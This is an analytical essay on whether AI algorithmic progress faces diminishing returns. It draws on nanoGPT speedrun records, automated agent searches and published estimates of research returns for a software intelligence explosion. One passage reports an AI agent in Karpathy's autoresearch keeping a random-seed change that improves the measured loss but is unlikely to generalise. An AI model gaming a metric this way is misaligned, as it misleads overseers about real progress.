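Hardware may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Amodei notes that the 1.68× left out "efficiency and hardware", which implies that the 4× may include them. Barnett cites an improvement in hardware performance per dollar of about 1.3× a year. Dividing the 4× by that leaves 3.1× a year, almost the same as the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Amodei's figure is therefore weak evidence that laboratories have many unpublished improvements. It is still well above the 1.24× a year that the crossed experiment found for public model recipes, but better data could account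 for most of that difference.

### What catching up shows

Developers who publish their work are not falling further behind the leading laboratories, as we would expect if secret methods gave those laboratories a large and growing advantage. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), and in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%.

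If other developers are only a few months behind the leading laboratories, the laboratories' unpublished methods can't be much better than theirs. Suppose that methods at the frontier improve 3-fold a year and training compute grows 4.2-fold, so effective compute grows 12.6-fold. A leading laboratory then has 3.5 times as much effective compute as a developer half a year behind. If it has three times as much actual compute, its methods are better by a factor of only 1.2.

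That calculation assumes that the open developer's scores reflect its own methods, but they could also reflect distillation. A company that trains on the outputs of a competitor's model can copy much of what the model does without learning how to build it. Open models could then keep pace on benchmarks even as the gap between their developers' methods and the leading laboratories' private ones widened. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish detailed designs, which show that they also make real improvements of their own, but not how much of their models' performance comes from those improvements.

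Staff moves could also explain the short lag, because researchers take what they know to their new employer even if they copy no documents. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team from Character.ai. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that engineers have also been leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. But these moves are between closed American companies, so they explain why those companies stay close together better than they explain the progress of open developers in China.

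Independent rediscovery better explains how reasoning models spread beyond OpenAI. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek published a working method with R1 four months later. OpenAI had already revealed that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning, and an approach is much easier to find when researchers know it works.

Published research gives a slightly delayed picture of private progress if laboratories catch up mainly through staff movement and rediscovery, because secrets then last only months. If they catch up mainly through distillation, the picture could be badly wrong. R1 suggests that the delay is short, at least for ideas whose effects are obvious to users. A better optimizer or a more efficient layer is easier to hide, because it shows mainly in a lower training bill, which the leading companies no longer disclose.

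## What repeated effort on one fixed training task shows

Secrecy, changing data and growing compute make it hard to tell from the history of frontier models whether ideas are running out. The nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest where Muon first succeeded, avoids most of these problems because the target and hardware stay the same and contestants publish the code behind each record. If contestants find the easy improvements first, gains should shrink as the contest goes on.

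### The rules and the record

Contestants race to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28 on about 10 million tokens of web text held back from training. At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of $e^{-3.28}$, or 3.8%. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's own description from early 2025, contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

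These rules exclude some real improvements. In January 2025 one contestant used a better tokenizer to reach the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99. The time didn't count because the tokens are part of the fixed data.

The baseline, from May 2024, is Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Training took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. Cunningham and Shetty report that by spring 2026 contestants had set 77 records, counting the baseline, and cut the time to 1.4 minutes. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) lists 15 more records, the fastest at 39.9 seconds, and presents his own time of 6.7 seconds from October 28, 2026, which is about 400 times faster than the baseline.

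| Period | Training time | New records | Speedup | Per record | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.9 minutes | 20 | 15× | 15% | 41% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 181 to 86 seconds | 56 | 2.1× | 1.3% | 5% |
| March to October 2026 | 86 to 39.9 seconds | 15 | 2.2× | 5% | 12% |
| October 28, 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 1 | 6.0× | | |

(The second period starts a few seconds higher because the organizers changed the timing rules and the software version.)

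Up to March 2026, the results look like a clear example of improvements getting harder to find. Contestants needed about 5 records for each doubling of speed in the first period and about 52 in the second. Then two records in 2026 reversed the trend. One cut the training time by 41% with several changes combined, and the other, by Brunborg, cut it by 83%.

An earlier pause had also been misleading. The record improved by less than 2% between February and July 2025, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalls that the contest seemed to have saturated after its first eight months. The record then fell by 20% in three months.

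### Nobody measured the effort

If every record took the same effort, the returns parameter $r$ would be 1.3 between the 10th and 20th improvements, 0.56 between the 20th and 76th, and 13 between the 76th and the latest. An estimate that varies this much is of little use for predicting the next record, and the assumption of equal effort is almost certainly wrong.

Contestants don't log their hours or failed experiments, but the limited evidence suggests that later records took more work. In autumn 2024, ten records in under seven weeks made training six times as fast. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds (0.7%), to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026. This is only one account, by students doing a class project, and experienced contestants might have needed fewer attempts.

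The pause in 2025 could mean that ideas had become scarce, or just that few people were looking for them. The contest fixes almost everything about the task but doesn't track how many people are trying, so its results alone can't test fishing-out.

### New ideas, imports and engineering

Much of the early progress came from methods that already existed. The table sorts some of the changes that Cunningham and Shetty describe.

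| Kind of change | Example | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | Muon, October 2024 | 21% |
| New idea | Links from early to late layers, adapted from a 2015 image model, November 2024 | 8% |
| New idea | Attention that combines pairs of heads, January 2026 | 3% |
| Import | Squared ReLU and query-key normalization, October 2024 | 32% |
| Import | FlexAttention, a software library for attention, November 2024 | 30% |
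| Engineering | New version of PyTorch, October 2024 | 8% |
| Engineering | Two chip operations merged into one, January 2026 | 0.9% |

The baseline was close to a 2019 design, so the first contestants could draw on years of published research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from the research team that compared LSTMs with transformers, therefore spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6× a year in operations saved. Spread over the 22 months that the contest had run, the same gain would be more than 6× a year. The steep fall between the first two periods is partly due to contestants using up the backlog of published ideas, so it is a poor measure of how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

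Ideas about the model and its training kept lowering the record time after the backlog was gone. For the 2025 drop, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates that add up to 19 seconds saved by ten machine-learning changes and 9 seconds saved by six engineering changes.

The largest gains of 2026 involved storing facts about short phrases instead of making the network learn them. In one record from early 2026, the model looked up stored numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens, which saved 5%. The bundle that saved 41% included a much bigger table of this kind, with 84.6 million rows. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which were mostly idle, to record which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from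 *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only one to five times in that collection, loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, but most of the benefit comes from ordinary phrases.

This is strong evidence that improvements were still available after two years of competition. It is weaker evidence about learning algorithms, because the hints draw on far more text than the network trains on. The contest was meant to hold data fixed, but the hints allowed entrants to benefit from more of it. In early 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens.

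### Searches by AI agents

Automated searches do record their failed attempts. In March 2026 Karpathy ran a program called autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one H100, and checks whether the loss has fallen. Cunningham and Shetty report that in about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the kept changes cut the training time the larger nanochat model needs to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

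About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and each success gained roughly half a percent. The 700 runs would take about 60 chip-hours, or $175 at the rate Karpathy paid to match GPT-2, not counting the cost of the agent. Small improvements were therefore still cheap to find in code that an expert had already tuned by hand. They included new constants for AdamW and a multiplier for query-key normalization. The agent also changed the random seed, which is unlikely to help in any other run. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not groundbreaking research, and found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

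A system from the company Recursive later lowered the loss on the same task to 0.9109 bits per byte of text, from a community best of 0.9372, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. It also beat that community result when it started from a plain transformer trained with AdamW. On the speedrun, it cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes a much larger search on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. Two AI agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent's entry needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents combined and tuned published methods well, but they failed to beat the baseline when Prime Intellect required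 every idea to be new.

The agents also tested new optimizers, often without first retuning the learning rate, a mistake familiar from the optimizer literature, and so dropped promising ideas too early. One of these was SOAP, which later became part of both agents' best entries.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while agents pick faster but reach only the lower branches. If $h$ is the share of ideas within the agents' reach, the share still unfound is

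$$h\,e^{-k_H x_H - k_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-k_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $k_H$ and $k_A$ are the rates at which each finds ideas. The first term covers the low ideas, which both can find, and the second covers ideas that only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 ideas, and agents can reach only 40 of them but search ten times as fast as people for the same money ($k_A = 1$, $k_H = 0.1$). Three units of spending on agents find 38 ideas, while the same spending on people finds 26. Doubling the spending raises the agents' total only to 39.9, but the people's to 45. It is best to spend about 1.8 units on agents and then switch to people, who find more ideas per unit after that point. If a new model lets agents reach 60 ideas, progress speeds up again.

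In an extended version, the agents' reach grows with the number of ideas already found. Progress then continues without people only if enough ideas lie just above the agents' current reach that finding them extends the reach by more than the last improvement did.

The model assumes fishing-out by giving the tree a fixed number of apples, so it can't be evidence for fishing-out. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real discoveries by people create new openings for agents. The model's predictions about agents can still be tested. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 AI models on the optimizer task, where the goal is to reduce the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290.

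| Older and newer model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7, Kimi K3 | 3,240, 3,135 | 3,240, 2,974 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,234, 3,160 | 3,234, 3,042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | 3,180, 3,045 | 3,018, 2,920 |

The newer model did better in each pair, as predicted. The results after 24 hours are the fairer comparison, because some runs lasted one day and others six.

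The evidence for a stall is mixed. Muse Spark 1.1 cut only 8 more steps after the first day of a run that lasted almost four days. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, cut 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week or so, so its progress had slowed sharply but not stopped. It reached 2,726 steps, but the human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600. This fits the idea that people find improvements agents miss, although the human contestants may also have had help from AI.

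Agents are also quickly getting better at speedrunning. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the code of earlier speedrun records and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. They struggled even with detailed hints, but a year later agents were setting records.

### Does any of this carry over to frontier models?

Some improvements from the speedrun are clearly useful outside it. Large open models now use Muon, and in a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

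The best direct test at a larger size came in October 2024, when the contest's organizer scaled up the then-current record to 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's version. At 124 million weights, the record at that time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. The comparison mixes loss with a benchmark score, but it suggests that most of the gain remained at twelve times the size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds similar gains in the contest's main version and in one with about 350 million weights, though the gains are slightly larger in the smaller models.

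Measuring time instead of operations makes only a small difference. The same post estimates that changes which save time without saving operations contributed a speedup of only about 1.1× over the contest. This must be a net figure, because three PyTorch upgrades alone gave a combined speedup of 1.13×. Other changes probably made the chips slightly less efficient per operation. The estimate also predates the latest records, which rely more on lower precision and previously idle processors. Such details matter more as runs shrink to a few seconds.

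A bigger problem is that contestants optimize one loss on one kind of text, and some tricks may work only at this model size. The organizer expects that methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping its output scores, won't scale. Hints about common phrases may also help a large model less, because it already predicts those phrases well. They could still help on rare passages, because models seldom memorize text they have seen only once, according to research Brunborg cites.

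The contest also can't reward an idea for working better at larger scale, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds no clear case of such an idea among the records. For example, by the formula of Tian and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts design that cuts compute 7.2-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP would cut it only about 2.7-fold at the $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP of a speedrun from early 2025, before counting any time lost moving data between experts. An idea that saved no compute at speedrun scale, but did at larger scales, would never appear in the records.

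## What the evidence implies for returns to research effort

The returns parameter $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The speedrun's records can't be used to determine $r$ because nobody logs the effort behind them. Several researchers have estimated $r$ for larger fields, and their central values range from 0.83 to 1.89. That range includes 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

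### The published estimates

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained the highest central estimate, 1.89 for language models, in November 2025. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier obtained the lowest, 0.83, from the history of chess programs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives 1.2, and Tadepalli gives 1.07. The ranges below come from Tadepalli's comparison.

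| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

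The estimate of 1.89 for $r$ depends on counting published papers as research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision. They also tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff with its computing budget. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than the 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency they assumed, so $r$ is about 0.96.

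Forethought starts from a measured value and adjusts it in five steps:

| Step | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Measured for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also allow more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls. The first adjustment doubles $r$, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Without this doubling, the other steps would give an $r$ of about 0.6.

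In the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ drops by a constant amount with every tenfold improvement in software and reaches zero at the best software physically achievable, which they put about ten tenfold improvements away. They reason that returns diminish more steeply in most other fields, so software will probably become more like them. That is a reasonable guess, but the 1.2 isn't evidence that returns are falling, because it already assumes they are.

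Being slightly above or below 1 also matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes

$$2^{\,0.3\,(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the one before. At $r = 1.2$ that is 3% less time per doubling, and at $r = 0.6$ it is 15% more. The difference becomes large only after many doublings.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most of these models treat research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that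 AI can perform.

A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of automated research doesn't grow. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything back. Even with unlimited AI labour on a share $a$ of the tasks, $L$ human researchers can achieve no more than

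$$L\,(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks could multiply research output by at most 6, and automating 90% could multiply it by at most about 370. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, the limits are 2 and 10.

Each condition has its own returns figure, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides yearly efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07. Both growth rates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For capability, he gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete in half of their attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to software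 and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

The capability figure depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, which is hard to know. Tadepalli estimated this from 96 test tasks. Only 15 of them take a person more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5. Projects that last for months could be much harder to automate than these tasks suggest.

Tadepalli then made 200,000 random draws of all the inputs from their ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges that he chose to span the published evidence.

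Efficiency growth matters most to the result. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. His central figure averages four sources that disagree. Taken alone, the falling price of open models would give an $r$ of 1.36, the historical trend in pretraining 1.15, and computer vision 1.07. The fourth source, the small improvements in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, excludes the gains that grow with scale and would give 0.10.

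### Turning yearly gains into returns

The same division works for the yearly gains from earlier sections. In the experiment that crossed yearly recipes with yearly data, the two together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45, and staff at leading laboratories has grown by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, so

$$r = \frac{\ln 1.57}{0.86} = \frac{0.45}{0.86} \approx 0.52$$

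At this rate, staff doubles about every 10 months and efficiency doubles about every 18 months. The last column of the table shows how much more effort each doubling of efficiency takes than the one before.

| Yearly gain | Period | $r$ | Effort per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24×, model recipes only | 2019–2025 | 0.25 | 16× |
| 1.57×, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 0.52 | 3.7× |
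| 2.1×, total in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 0.86 | 2.2× |
| 3×, historical trend in pretraining | 2012–2023 | 1.28 | 1.7× |

With staff growing this fast, efficiency has to improve 2.4-fold a year for $r$ to reach 1. Only the historical trend does so.

These values of $r$ are illustrative, because the periods don't match. The staff figure describes growth since late 2022, so it overlaps with only about a year of the two longer periods. If effort grew half as fast over each period, every $r$ in the table would double. Tadepalli acknowledges the same problem in his estimate, which combines staff growth since late 2022 with price data from April 2024 to November 2025.

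It is also unclear whose effort to count. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, according to figures Tadepalli cites. If effort is measured this way, even the 1.24-fold gain from model recipes gives an $r$ of about 1, and his central estimate rises from 1.07 to 4.4. The sector-wide count fits the crossed experiment better in one respect, because the experiment's recipes were public and drew on work from the whole field, but the count also includes many people who never work on language models. Laboratory headcount includes sales and support staff. If those departments have grown faster than research, headcount overstates the growth in effort and makes returns look too low.

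Staff is only one input to research. When Tadepalli also counts experiment compute, effort grows by 1.15 log points a year and his estimate falls to 0.80. Depending on how effort is measured, his estimate of 1.07 could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to more than 4 for the same rate of past AI improvement.

### Why these estimates can't detect falling returns

Dividing one growth rate by another gives the right $r$ only if both rates were constant. The research equation shows what happens otherwise. Taking logarithms and following the change over time gives

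$$\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ that of effort. When $g_A$ is constant, the left side is zero and $r$ equals $g_A/g_R$. In general,

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} + \frac{1}{\beta g_R}\,\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}$$

The correction can be large. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the value behind Forethought's median estimate, and effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, then a simple ratio of 1.07 corresponds to a true $r$ of about 0.6 when the growth rate of efficiency is falling by 10% a year, and about 1.5 when it is rising by 10% a year. No published series on efficiency is precise enough to tell these cases apart.

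Even a perfectly measured average would hide a decline. If $r$ were 2 in the first half of a period and 0.5 in the second, with effort growing steadily, the ratio for the whole period would be about 1.25. That looks like healthy returns, even though by the end each doubling would take four times as much effort as the last.

Efficiency may not have grown at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The index also rises when developers use more compute, so the change may not reflect efficiency. If efficiency growth did speed up, estimates that assume constant growth are too low for recent years.

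A test for a trend in $r$ would need several measurements of efficiency over time, all against the same older method and at the same amounts of compute. It would also need a matching record of effort from the same organizations, covering researchers' time, experiment compute, work by AI systems and failed projects. The record would have to start early, because the test uses cumulative effort.

Detecting a fall in $r$ would require much more precise measurements than today's. If staff grows by 0.86 log points a year, a fall in $r$ from 1.5 to 0.75 would eventually lower the yearly gain from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold. Ho and colleagues' interval for the historical trend, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, contains both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that laboratories could release much more of the relevant data. Two of its researchers co-wrote a paper on self-improving AI that lists the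 figures they would like to see.

### Gains that really came from bigger training runs

Epoch AI points out that nearly all the models behind these estimates omit gains that grow with scale. They assume progress comes from research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments, so they count gains from larger training runs as results of research effort.

Another Forethought piece, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, uses the 2025 figures from Gundlach and colleagues to show how much this could matter. Holding compute at $10^{18}$ FLOP reduces the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. With staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, that lowers $r$ from about 1.4 to about 0.7. The lower value is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without more chips. Even that value probably overstates future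 returns, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single idea, the transformer.

Epoch AI also gives a reason to think $r$ could be higher. Many estimates assume that efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but Ho guesses 10-fold. The faster rate would about double $r$, from 1.28 to 2.7 in the worked example, rather than raise it several-fold as Epoch AI expects, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the gain. The faster rate also includes post-training and may not apply to the years before reasoning models. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

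### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI systems could multiply the labour available for research without adding any compute for experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for three cases. In the terms used here, they are:

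| Relationship between labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Labour can largely replace compute | $r > 1$ |
| Labour can partly replace compute | $r \times$ labour's share $> 1$ |
| Labour is useless without more compute | $\beta < 0$, so ideas get easier to find |

The middle case gives the much-discussed threefold cut in estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research spending goes to compute and one third to people. If each input contributes in proportion to its share, doubling labour alone raises research output by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26. Their estimates then fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The cut doesn't apply to Forethought's estimate of 1.2, which already allows for fixed compute by giving labour a share of one half.

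Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily compute and employees can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of their model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with 2.6% more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can easily replace employees, and vice versa.

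But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at that scale became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without running more frontier-scale experiments would achieve nothing.

The second result is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run, which is the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

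If frontier-scale experiments limit research, and their number hasn't grown, then effective research effort hasn't grown either. Steady progress would then imply, oddly, that there has been no fishing-out: $\beta$ would be zero, meaning that ideas have not been getting harder to find.

Direct evidence suggests that the need for large experiments is a real but partial bottleneck on research. Small experiments can replace many large ones, but researchers still have to run some large ones to find out which results hold. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week.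 The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Data work and new pools of ideas

Data may be less exposed to these limits. Epoch AI raises the possibility of an explosion driven only by better reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice problems and checking programs that models learn from. AI systems can write such problems, filter text and test a dataset on small models. If labour's share in data work were two thirds instead of one third, holding compute fixed would reduce Ho and Whitfill's estimate from 1.89 to 1.26, which is still above the threshold.

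Easy automation increases the amount of effort that goes into data but doesn't change how much each doubling of effort achieves. If effort is measured by laboratory staff, the 1.51-fold yearly gain from data in the crossed experiment gives an $r$ of about 0.48, nearly twice the figure for model recipes. But laboratory headcount leaves out much of the work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and much of that pays for people at other companies. If that outside work has grown faster than the laboratories' own staff, the true returns to data work are below 0.48. Better data may also help more at larger scale, in which case data research would have the same compute limits as architecture research.

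New lines of research can also make up for exhausted ones, and larger computers may have made some of the new lines possible. Forethought suggests that researchers have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, including algorithms that would have been useless on smaller machines. To adjust for this, it compares two studies of image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in one study and every 16 months in the other, which held the level of performance fixed. Forethought therefore multiplies $r$ by 9/16 for the case where hardware stops growing.

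Reasoning models gave researchers another set of ideas to explore in 2024, when pretraining was already mature. They are the best recent argument against extrapolating from any single component, since a measurement of optimizers or normalization would have missed them. But such advances are rare. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and major new ideas arriving years apart. An estimate of $r$ will be too high for the long run if it comes from the years just after a major new idea, and too low if it comes from the years just before one.

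### AI systems as part of the research effort

Counting people was a tolerable way to measure research labour until about 2024, but it no longer is, because AI now does some of the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its own model. Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it.

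OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of the share of research tasks its agents finish without human help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

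The effect on $r$ depends on how much an agent's workday is worth. The table assumes that agents contributed almost nothing a year earlier, that staff grew by 0.86 log points, and that efficiency still improved 3-fold.

| Value of an agent-workday | Yearly growth in effort | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4× | 1.28 |
| A tenth of a human workday | 3.1× | 0.97 |
| Half a human workday | 6.0× | 0.61 |
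| A full human workday | 9.7× | 0.48 |

These figures exaggerate the fall in returns, because when yearly effort jumps, cumulative effort rises more slowly, and new work takes time to produce results. But if AI adds a lot of useful research labour and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate as before, returns have still fallen.

The amount of useful labour AI adds is disputed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that AI quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

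Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity boost, about ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a 5-fold speedup of labour would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, doubling labour would speed up progress by 14% on Anthropic's figure and by 35% on Redwood's. Anthropic's figure therefore implies a much tighter bottleneck and much smaller gains from automating research.

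The most cautious published estimate of AI's overall effect on the pace of research comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that it has become less confident in this judgement. Even a smaller boost would mean that part of a steady improvement in efficiency was due to AI. If AI did double the pace of research while efficiency kept improving 3-fold a year, the same staff without AI would have managed only about 1.7-fold.
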